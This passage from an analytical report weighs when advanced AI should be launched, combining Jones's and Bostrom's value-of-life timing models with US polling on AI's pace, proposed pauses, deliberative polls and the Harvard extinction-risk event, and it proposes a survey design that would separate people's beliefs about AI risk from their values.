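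Jones's limits compare launching now with never launching, but he notes that it may be better to delay until the risk is lower. In Bostrom's worked case, the risk is 50% today and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year. Under those assumptions and with a gamma of 2, Jones's second model gives a best delay of about 81 years if unlimited wealth is the only benefit. The risk at launch would be under 1%, but 55% of the people alive today would have died in the meantime. If AI also halved the death rate, the best delay would be about 34 years, and with 1,400-year lives it would be 24. Neither Jones nor Bostrom gives these delays, which come from combining their models. Bostrom's own figure is 8.8 years, largely because he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, while Jones assumes 1%. A modeller should therefore favour waiting for most of a lifetime if they think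 of AI mainly as a source of wealth, but not if they expect it to defeat ageing.

### What society should pay for safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes it for granted that AI will arrive and asks what society should spend to make it safer. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life has a statistical value of $10 million, which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which money could remove, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people already alive.

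Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied the risk from 0% to 2%, along with the other inputs. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations the recommended amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones compares these sums with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States lost when people cut back their activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. The comparison is suggestive, but he notes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

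More spending on safety can reduce the risk at launch without justifying an earlier launch. In Bostrom's worked case, if extra money doubled the pace of safety work, the best delay would hardly change, but the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 19%.

### The leap from small risks to large ones

All of these limits start from choices about very small risks. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, define the quantity as a "local tradeoff rate" between money and the risk of death, and the Department of Transportation warns that a constant value is not appropriate for substantially larger risks. Jones uses the roofers' premium to fix the value of life at today's consumption, then relies on gamma to extend the calculation to larger risks rather than simply multiplying the premium by a thousand. But the choices behind the premium contain almost no information about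 gamma. The next table shows this by giving the permanent level of consumption, as a multiple of today's, that would just compensate someone for a one-off risk of death in Jones's two formulas, with no other growth.

| One-off risk of death | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0006 | 1.0006 |
| 1% | 1.062 | 1.065 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3 |
| 14% | 2.7 | 43 |
| 28% | 10 | No amount is enough |

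Two roofers, one with each value of gamma, would ask for the same wage premium for the risks of their job. But if both were offered ten times their income in exchange for a 14% risk of death, one would readily accept and the other would refuse. Because their wages would be the same, wage data cannot show which of them is typical.

One way around this is to look at how the value of a statistical life rises with income. In Jones's formulas, a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life by (gamma + 1/6)%, or about 2.2% if gamma is 2. Empirical estimates are much lower. One survey of the evidence that the Department of Transportation relied on finds a rise of 0.5% to 0.6% for each 1% of income, and another finds close to 1%. If consumption keeps pace with income, these figures imply a gamma of about 0.4 or 0.8. When gamma is below 1, the value of life has no upper limit, and at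 0.4 a tenfold rise in consumption would justify a 45% risk of extinction.

Studies of financial markets find that people behave as if their gamma were above 1, and often well above it, while their choices about safety seem to imply a lower one, as Kaplow describes in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*. Evans and Smith explain part of the gap. People who face an unexpected expense may change how much they work, which affects both their risk aversion and how the value they place on safety varies with income. A commitment such as a mortgage alters that response. Even so, a modeller who wants to infer gamma from people's behaviour has to decide which behaviour to rely on. Jones prefers values above 1 partly because, at a gamma of 1 or less, society would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for unlimited wealth, which he finds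 unappealing. That judgment is reasonable, but it is about what people ought to accept rather than what their choices reveal.

Some research covers larger risks, which would be more informative. *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint* (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2021) estimates that a person would pay $251,000 to avoid certain death, about a twentieth of the $4.98 million that the same model gives as the value of a statistical life. A person facing a gunman can hand over only what they have or can borrow, so the lower figure does not show that people value their lives at a twentieth of the official figures. A roofer who wants more money for more danger has no such limit. A launch of advanced AI resembles the roofer's situation, since people would accept a risk in return for a gain. The gain they would require can grow much faster than the risk, as the table shows.

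Surveys do not easily fill the gap either. Answers about tiny risks often do not rise in proportion to the risk. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suspect that such risks are too small to mean anything to respondents, and propose asking about larger ones. The closest evidence from real choices comes from operations like Ruth's, where a patient accepts a risk of several per cent for more years of life. Using these choices avoids both extrapolating from tiny risks and converting risk into money, but the people who choose surgery are ill and have little to lose.

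### One value for everybody

Timing models concern everyone alive, but Jones's ratio of six describes an average American. He notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, and his formula makes the difference very large. With a gamma of 2 and no other growth, unlimited wealth would justify a 14% risk of death for an average American, 7% for someone who consumes twice as much, and 29% for someone who consumes half as much. For someone who consumes a seventh of the average, about $5,700 a year, the formula implies that a year of life is worth nothing and any risk short of certain death is acceptable, and it implies that anyone below that level would be better off dead.

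A large part of the world's population lives on less than $5,700 a year, and most of these people plainly want to go on living. The formula is therefore wrong for them. This is a more serious problem than uncertainty about the ratio of six, because the people for whom it fails are also those with the most to gain from cheaper medicine and faster growth. A modeller would need estimates from poor countries as well as a formula that survives them. (Whether a dollar should also count for more when it goes to someone poorer is a matter of how to combine people's preferences.)

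Age is a further complication. The Department of Transportation's policy is to assign every life the same value, regardless of age. If Ruth's life and her granddaughter's are both worth $14.2 million, and Ruth can expect fifteen more years while the girl can expect sixty, then each of Ruth's years is worth four times as much as each of the girl's. With a gamma of 2, unlimited wealth would then justify a risk of under 6% for Ruth and 19% for her granddaughter. Bostrom's life-year models tend to favour earlier launches for the old, so the choice between valuing lives and valuing years can reverse which of the two should prefer an earlier launch.

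American regulators have not settled whether to value children's lives more than adults'. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, or as much as $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission dropped the practice in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, whose estimates helped establish the field and who saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

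Even better data on the value of a statistical life would not show what Ruth would pay to protect her granddaughter, or what either of them would pay for humanity to survive. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, describes the value as what people will pay for small reductions in "their own risk of dying". A roofer's wage is therefore not evidence of these other wishes, though people's decisions to have children and to leave them money may be.

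### Choices made in ignorance or for other reasons

A wage premium reveals how workers value safety only if they know how dangerous their jobs are and could have taken safer ones. The Department of Transportation acknowledges that workers may overestimate or underestimate a risk, although some of them know more about their own workplace than any researcher does. On the second condition, Dorman and Boden's *Risk without reward* (2023) rejects the idea that higher wages compensate workers for danger, calling it a myth in its subtitle. If they are right, a roofer who earns no premium may simply have had no better offer, while an economist who inferred his preferences from his wage would conclude that he didn't mind the danger.

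The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman have made more general criticisms. Sen points out that people sometimes act from commitment, knowingly doing something worse for themselves because they think it is right. A nurse who stays on the ward during an epidemic, for example, has not shown that she places a low value on her life. Hausman objects that choices result from preferences and beliefs together, so nobody can infer the preference without knowing the belief, as with Ruth's consent to surgery.

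Despite Hausman's objection, researchers can infer what people wanted from their choices when they know what those people believed, as they may after a careful conversation between doctor and patient. But with AI, people's beliefs about the risk range from almost none to near certainty, and few choices in daily life depend on them. Sen's objection is harder to answer with more data, because the nurse's choice does express something she values. Whether to count that value depends on whether the model is about her welfare or about everything she cares for.

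The same difficulties arise with choices that seem to show whether people want much longer lives. Suppose that each cigarette shortens a smoker's life by ten minutes. At $355,000 for a year of life, which is the official $14.2 million spread over 40 years, a pack of twenty takes away $135 worth of life, on top of its price. It's hard to believe most smokers get $135 of pleasure from a pack. They might value their last years much less than the official figure implies, or doubt that smoking will harm them. But many smokers want to stop and can't, so their smoking is poor evidence of what they want even now, let alone on reflection.

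Medical choices also reflect motives other than the value people place on life. A patient who refuses a last round of chemotherapy may be refusing months of nausea and would gladly take the extra time without it. Another may accept every treatment because she pays for none of it or because her family presses her to. People who skip exercise and medical check-ups show that they dislike effort and inconvenience now for a small gain decades later. None of these choices is much like being offered decades of healthy life without giving anything up, which is what a successful launch would provide in Bostrom's model.

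The low take-up of cryonics is weak evidence that people don't want to live longer. Companies offer to freeze people's bodies after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and very few people sign up. Suppose that it costs $30,000, and that someone values a second life at the official figure for this one. Cryonics is worth the price to her only if she thinks the chance of revival is above about 0.2%. Anyone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can therefore refuse and still very much want to live longer. Low take-up would be informative only among people who were confident that cryonics worked, and even they might refuse because they dread waking up among strangers, with everybody they loved long dead. That reason wouldn't apply to a cure for ageing that their families could also have.

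### Whether using AI shows a wish for speed

Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, but this doesn't show that they want faster development than their more cautious answers to pollsters suggest. A patient may ask a chatbot about her heart medication and also want companies to build the next model slowly. Her use shows that she finds today's product worth the money or time she spends on it, but she isn't choosing when the next one arrives. If she cancelled her subscription, she would lose a helpful service and development would continue at the same speed, so she would have little reason to cancel even if she thought the industry should stop tomorrow.

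Paying extra for early access to a new model seems closer to showing a preference for faster AI development, but the buyer is partly paying for a head start over other people and may not want everyone to have the model sooner. Lawyers and students may also use AI mainly because their rivals do, much as Anthropic's pace depends on its competitors' pace.

An experiment on social media shows that people can use a product and still prefer that it didn't exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes the study of more than 1,000 American college students, whose full results the researchers published as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage truthful answers, they told students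 that they might receive a randomly drawn offer, but only if their answers suggested they would accept it. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users wanted $47.

The researchers then asked the students how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university, including themselves, to leave the platform together. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6. The average TikTok user therefore valued having the app at $55 but would also have paid to be rid of it if the others left too. Including students who did not use the platforms raised the averages to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among users who wanted a collective exit, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok.

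The effect on other users explains only part of the difference. In a separate question, the researchers told students that all the other participants would also receive an offer to leave, so the network would probably shrink. TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave, down from $55. Most of the drop from $55 to minus $24 therefore came from users' dislike of being left out while others stay.

The students' choices and statements do not match perfectly. In the experiment, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus, but only 33% said in the survey that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the share was lower in the experiment (46%) than in the survey (57%). Some mismatch is to be expected, because four weeks without an app on one campus is a much smaller change than a world without it. The mismatch means that neither percentage can be taken as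 the true share of users who feel trapped. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that other groups may feel differently.

The experiment's logic applies well to AI, but its dollar amounts do not. When others already use a product, a person's choice to use it too doesn't show whether she is glad it exists. How often AI users are trapped in this way is a separate question. When the same researchers asked about a maps app, which people use for information and convenience, only 5% would have preferred a world without it. Someone who uses AI to translate a letter is in much the same position as someone looking up a route, while a student who uses it because her classmates seem to be using it for their essays is closer to the Instagram users. The same student may use AI in both ways at different times.

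Researchers could put a version of the question to AI users on a campus, with real money at stake. They could ask each student what they would pay to get a new model a month later than everyone else, or to avoid the delay, first for themselves alone and then for the whole campus. If students who would have to be paid $50 to wait alone would themselves pay to have everyone wait, their everyday use of AI would be a bad guide to the pace they want. The results would still concern grades, convenience and keeping up with friends. A student's month without the model would not change the chance of a catastrophe, so researchers could not infer from her price how much of that risk she would accept for an earlier cure.

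## What people say about the pace of AI, before and after deliberation

Nobody can buy an earlier or later launch of superintelligence, so the most direct way to learn which people want is to ask them. American pollsters asked about the pace of AI many times in 2025 and 2026, and most respondents wanted slower development. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). But Americans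 seem to want to slow AI development rather than stop it, according to a September 2026 poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

### Polls on pauses and bans

Support for a pause is about as high. In the summer of 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about "a temporary pause" on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". In its report, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% supported the pause and 16% opposed it. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from new technology, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), based on a survey of 2,000 adults. It found that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The same share said that superhuman AI should not be developed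 until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30% chose "never".

In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and 68% supported it, Common Dreams reports. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Voters had to accept or reject the ban and the pause together, so the 68% does not show how many want superintelligence never to arrive.

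Differences in question wording may have contributed to the apparent steep rise in these figures since April 2023, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose one. YouGov had found support of 58% to 61% shortly before. Rethink Priorities thought its figure might be lower because it had told respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with the pause, but one of YouGov's versions had also mentioned opposition and still found 60% support, so this may not be the whole explanation. Results differed more on a broader question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while Monmouth University had found only 9% a few months earlier, after describing AI as computers that can think for themselves and offering fewer possible answers.

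A question repeated every year is better evidence of a trend. Nearly four in ten Americans told Bentley University and Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, according to Semafor. Gallup notes that this reversed two years of improving attitudes.

A person-affecting model should cover everyone alive today, and Americans are about 4% of that population. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 study of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which people in developed countries mostly expressed worry and those in developing countries excitement. One would expect this from Jones's models, since poorer people have more to gain from growth. The study predates ChatGPT, so the contrast may have changed. If it has lasted, American polls overstate how much the world's population wants to slow AI down.

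### Whether older people want AI sooner

Counting life-years tends to favour earlier launches for older people, so comparing age groups gives a rough test of the timing models. Some polling fits what the models predict. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, people under thirty were more concerned about the pace than people sixty and over. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports a similar pattern in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from autumn 2026, in which 65% of people under thirty called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those forty and over.

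Other results point the opposite way. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that 41% of those under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The institute used volunteers from online panels, which may partly explain the different result, but it also asked a different question. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that the oldest Americans were the most supportive of a pause, even though belief in extinction from AI declined with age.

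That last combination is hard to explain as self-interest, as the life-year models define it. On Bostrom's assumptions, an old woman who thinks extinction is unlikely should want a launch soon. If she supports a pause anyway, she may doubt that AI will do anything for her health, or she may be thinking of a granddaughter, as Ruth was.

### What a pause question leaves out

A "temporary pause" could last six months or thirty years, and a pause "until AI is proven safe" has no definite length. Suppose "proven safe" means a catastrophe probability of 1%, and the probability today is 50%. The next table applies Bostrom's life-year formula to such a pause, using his lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years. Launching today would give an average of 700 years of life.

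| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Length of the pause | People now alive who die first | Average further years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 years | 13% | 1,209 |
| 10% | 37 years | 60% | 572 |
| 5% | 76 years | 85% | 240 |

If safety work goes quickly, the pause is far better for living people than an immediate launch. If it goes slowly, they lose more life-years to the pause than they gain from the reduced danger, and a shorter pause would be better for them. Respondents almost certainly had no such numbers in mind, so a modeller who read their answers as a demand for 1% risk, however many life-years were lost by waiting, would be attributing to them a preference they had not expressed.

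Pollsters also tend to be vague about what people would give up in a pause. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a 2025 Harris poll in which 77% of Americans wanted companies to take their time and build AI properly from the start, even if breakthroughs came later as a result. This is closer to the choice in a timing model, but a "breakthrough" could be a cure for cancer or a better phone. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, cites a Gallup result that 80% want the government to put AI safety first even if development slows. Slower development is an abstract loss, and nobody told the respondents how long it might delay their own medical treatments.

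Support for a pause may also depend on who would comply. A voter may favour a pause that binds every country and oppose one that binds only American companies. The bill from Sanders and Casar would direct the United States to seek international agreements, but respondents have to guess whether China would sign one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll that explicitly mentioned the rivalry between countries. The table below compares its result with the Harris poll and three of the AI Policy Institute's questions. The ban the institute asked about would have applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

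| Choice | More cautious option | Less cautious option | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 | Balara |
| Create AI slowly and get it right, or quickly with mistakes | 77% | 23% | Axios |
| Ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| Ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
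| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |

Support for the same ban falls from 63% to 21% when the alternative changes from no rules to safety standards. These answers are consistent, since most voters rank standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. The institute found the same pattern for data centres, where support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative came with safeguards. This matters for timing models because many people asked to choose between launching now and never launching may say "never" when they would choose "later, with precautions" if they could. Their answers would then be a poor guide to how long they want to wait.

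The Future of Life Institute's survey covered both outcomes that a timing model compares. In Bryson Gillette's figures, 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% considered human extinction a good reason not to. But respondents rated each reason separately, so they never had to say how much risk of extinction they would accept to end disease, ageing and death. The ratings are also noisy. Another 23% called potential extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may have meant it, but others probably misread the scale and meant that extinction would be bad.

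The number a modeller needs most is the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest risk of catastrophe people would accept for a cure or a longer life. None of the questions described so far required people to state it.

### Why one answer cannot fix a model's values

Even a clear answer to a clear question would not be enough. Suppose three people each expect 40 more years of life without advanced AI, do not discount the future, and tell a pollster "do not launch". The formula for launching now or never gives their thresholds.

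| Gamma | Years expected after a successful launch | Acceptable-risk threshold | Catastrophe probability the person believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 1,400 | 30% | 35% |
| 0 | 45 | 11% | 15% |

Suppose three people oppose launching an advanced AI for different reasons. The first is not averse to risk but thinks a launch would almost certainly kill everyone. The second is very cautious, and the third doubts that AI would extend lives much. If new safety research convinced all three that the risk was 20%, only the first two would change their answer. A trial showing that AI-designed drugs could stop ageing would change only the third person's answer. A modeller who inferred strong risk aversion from all three answers would be right only about the second person.

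In Rethink Priorities' 2023 estimates, only 22% of adults thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely, yet 51% supported a pause. Even if all of that 22% supported a pause, more than half of supporters did not think extinction was that likely, so many must have had other reasons. People who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, which suggests that general expectations about AI influence people's answers, as well as any particular fear of extinction.

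Some people may want AI to develop more slowly because they fear losing their jobs. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says his main concern is that self-driving trucks will take work like his. Wanting to keep his job is a legitimate preference, but it has little to do with the chance that superintelligence kills everyone or cures his diseases. Others may want a slower pace because they distrust the businesses using AI. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor, and someone who distrusts them might accept the same technology sooner from somebody else.

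People also distinguish between what AI does to society and what it does to them. In the Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but respondents split almost evenly, 50% to 49%, on whether it was good or bad for them personally. When people are asked about the pace of AI without specifying which effect is meant, many probably answer with society in mind, but a model that counts each person's own prospects requires their views on how AI affects them personally.

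Asking people directly about their beliefs does not fully solve the problem either, because ordinary words for probability also convey value judgments. A third of the Ipsos respondents said the growth of AI brought a "high risk" of human extinction. One respondent might mean a 60% chance, while another might mean 3% and call it high because the outcome is so terrible. The second answer already includes a judgment about how bad extinction is, so a modeller who relied on it to put a large catastrophe probability into the formula would count that judgment twice.

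Support for human control of AI is similarly hard to interpret. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, but this answer doesn't show why. They may want control because they want to survive, in which case the life-year models already include their concern. Or they may want people to remain in charge even if handing over control would be perfectly safe, which would be a separate value.

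### How researchers and the public weigh risks and benefits

People who work on AI are more relaxed about it than the public. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 replies from researchers who had published AI papers, whom they contacted in the summer of 2024. Only 9% of them thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of respondents in a 2023 national survey of the British public.

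The two groups largely agreed about harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. They disagreed far more about benefits. 36% of the British public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. This suggests that some of the public's caution resembles that of the third person in the table above, who sees little to gain. The disagreement about benefits is mostly about facts, and could be partly settled if AI led to better medicine.

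The comparison has weaknesses. Fewer than one in twelve of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey. The researchers came from 92 countries, while the public sample was British, and both surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Researchers may also see AI's benefits more clearly because they understand the technology, or overrate them because they have built careers on it.

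Brauner and colleagues come closer to separating people's expectations of AI from how they weigh its risks and benefits. They had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts rate short descriptions of possible developments, drawn from a list of 71 that ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated how likely, risky and useful a development was, and how good or bad it was overall. The experts expected more of the developments to happen and thought them less risky and more useful. In judging a development overall, the public gave its risk half as much weight as its benefit, while the experts gave risk a third as much weight as benefit.

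The public and the experts could agree on every factual rating and still disagree about which development is better. For example, both might rate one development two points more useful than another but five points riskier. With the public's weights, the extra risk cancels two and a half points of benefit, so the riskier development is worse. With the experts' weights, it cancels only about 1.7 points, so the riskier development is slightly better. Even the public gives more weight to benefits than to risks. This is consistent with most Americans wanting AI to slow down, because most of the developments in the study were nothing like extinction. For the same reason, and because a point on a rating scale has no fixed value in lives or years, the weights cannot supply a value of gamma.

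### How deliberation works

An ordinary poll records what people think on the day. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers first ask a random sample the usual questions, then invite them to a weekend of discussion and send them briefing papers that advocates on each side have checked. Participants talk in small groups with a trained moderator, question experts who disagree with one another, and at the end answer the same questions again. Ideally, a comparison group that took no part answers them too, so that researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the month's news.

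A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and takes longer. Organisers choose members by lot, often between 50 and 150, and adjust the draw so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and similar traits. Over several weekends, the members hear evidence, debate, draft recommendations and vote on them. They also give reasons for their recommendations. A modeller would find this advice harder to use than before-and-after percentages, but the reasons might show whether people were thinking of jobs, grandchildren or their own deaths.

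Organisers have used such methods for AI, but not necessarily to decide when to launch it. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants broadly accepted that a chatbot could draw on a user's earlier conversations as long as the user knew about it. The forum shows that a large and varied group can discuss a technical subject and reach usable conclusions. However, the participants' views on privacy give little indication of what they would say about extinction risk.

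### The Harvard event

A smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), did measure beliefs about extinction before and after discussion. It surveyed the audience at an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

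About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, and those who knew little about the subject beforehand were the most likely to change theirs.

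| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and their estimates were high before the talk began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median estimate of 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possibility that people felt some pressure to report higher estimates after the talk. There was also no comparison group and no opposing speaker of equal standing, and Kestin and Soares were themselves the speaker and the moderator. The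 event was therefore much closer to a persuasive lecture with good questions than to a deliberative poll.

Even so, the changes would matter a good deal in a timing model. In Bostrom's worked case, where safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, raising today's catastrophe probability from 50% to 70% lengthens the best delay from 8.8 years to 15.4. The rise in the mean would lengthen it from 9.0 years to 11.3. An hour's discussion would thus have added somewhere between two and seven years to the recommended wait without changing anyone's values. (The Harvard question also included outcomes in which people survive without power, so the answers overstate the chance of death that the formula requires.)

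### What a change of mind can show

If Ruth said "slow down" on Friday and "carry on" on Sunday, after a weekend of balanced discussion, her first answer was not a settled preference. Her second answer is more likely to be close to her reflective preference if the discussion corrected a mistake, such as a belief that superintelligence already existed. But an answer is not more reflective just because it came later. She may have changed her mind because she deferred to a confident neighbour or heard the best speaker last.

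The Harvard results give a reason for caution about treating a change of opinion as an improvement. Before the event, newcomers and people who knew the arguments well gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those with less prior knowledge tended to give higher estimates. If the newcomers had mainly been catching up on information, one might expect them to end up near the people who already had it. They may have overreacted to a persuasive speaker, or the well-read may have been too attached to their old opinions to learn anything. The data fit both explanations, but only ten people described themselves as experts, and two of them lowered their estimates, so that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

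The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%, and those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as additional evidence that people were updating their beliefs. It probably is, but people can also become more confident when something entertaining misleads them, and the increase does not rule that out.

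The event also revealed almost nothing about values. Nobody asked the audience when they would launch advanced AI or how much risk they would accept for longer lives. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. A person could move to "strongly agree" because she now thought extinction more likely or because she now cared more about preventing it.

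### A survey that would separate beliefs from values

A better survey would first ask people to put numbers on their beliefs. Respondents would estimate their own chance of dying in a catastrophe if companies launched superintelligence this year, in five years, or in fifteen. They would also say how long they expect to live without superintelligence, and how long after a successful launch. Comparing the risk estimates across dates would show how much people think waiting would reduce the risk. Someone who puts it at 50% for every date has no safety reason to wait, even if the risk frightens her.

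The next part would set those beliefs aside by supplying the facts. The interviewer might ask Ruth to imagine that she has 40 healthy years left, and that a treatment would extend this to an average of 1,400 but might kill her at once, and then ask her the highest risk of death at which she would take it. One answer would not be enough to determine both her gamma and her discount rate. If she says 50%, she might have a gamma of about 0.8 and not discount the future at all, or have a gamma of zero and discount it at about 2.4% a year. A second question, in which the treatment only doubles her remaining life to 80 years, would distinguish these two possibilities.

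| Values | Highest risk for 1,400 years | Highest risk for 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma of about 0.8, no discounting | 50% | 13% |
| Gamma of 0, discount rate of about 2.4% | 50% | 26% |

Real answers would be messier than this. Ruth may not believe in 1,400 years of life and may substitute something she finds plausible, so the interviewer should ask afterwards what she pictured. Some people will refuse the treatment at any risk. The analyst should record their reasons rather than assign them a gamma, since they may be following a moral rule or may dislike the question. It would also help to check that people understand the percentages, by asking them to choose between treatments where one is plainly better.

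Later questions would change one thing at a time. The same gamble could apply to Ruth's family, and then to everyone alive, to show whether she treats other people's lives as she treats her own. Another version could keep everybody safe but hand important decisions to AI, to test whether she values human control for its own sake. For pauses, the survey would state the length, the delay to new treatments and the countries that would comply, and vary these at random between respondents. Comparing answers about a two-year pause in America alone with answers about a two-year pause everywhere would show how much of the opposition to pauses comes from fear that rivals would carry on.

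The analyst could then combine each person's beliefs and values in a timing model and compare the recommended date with that person's answer to "too fast, too slow or about right?". If the model recommends a launch next year for Ruth and she still answers "too fast", the interviewer would show her the conflict and ask which part she wants to change. She might lower her estimate of the benefits or say that the questions didn't ask about her granddaughter, and her explanation would be more informative than another percentage.

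Finally, researchers could repeat the whole survey with deliberation. A random half of the respondents would spend a weekend in balanced discussion, with the order of speakers varying between groups, and the other half would not. Everyone would answer again on the Monday and six months later. If the discussion changed people's estimates of risk but not the gambles they would accept, their first and second answers would disagree about facts. If it changed the gambles too, and groups that heard the same speakers in a different order gave different answers, a modeller would have no good reason to treat either group's answers as what people would want on reflection.

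## What people say about living much longer

Nearly all of the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from the centuries of life that would follow a successful launch. If Ruth doesn't want those centuries, the models count a benefit she would turn down. Pollsters and health economists have asked people about longer lives, but almost always about adding years or decades.

### Polls on life extension

The best-known poll dates from spring 2013, when the Pew Research Center telephoned a representative sample of over 2,000 American adults and asked whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120. Pew's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) reports that 56% said no. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about 11 years more than American life expectancy at the time, according to Medical News Today. Only 9% wanted to live past 100, as Sagon (2013) reports in *Who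 Wants to Live to 120?*. The median ideal lifespan was also 90 among people aged 65 and over, according to Demo Memo's *Living to Age 120* (2013).

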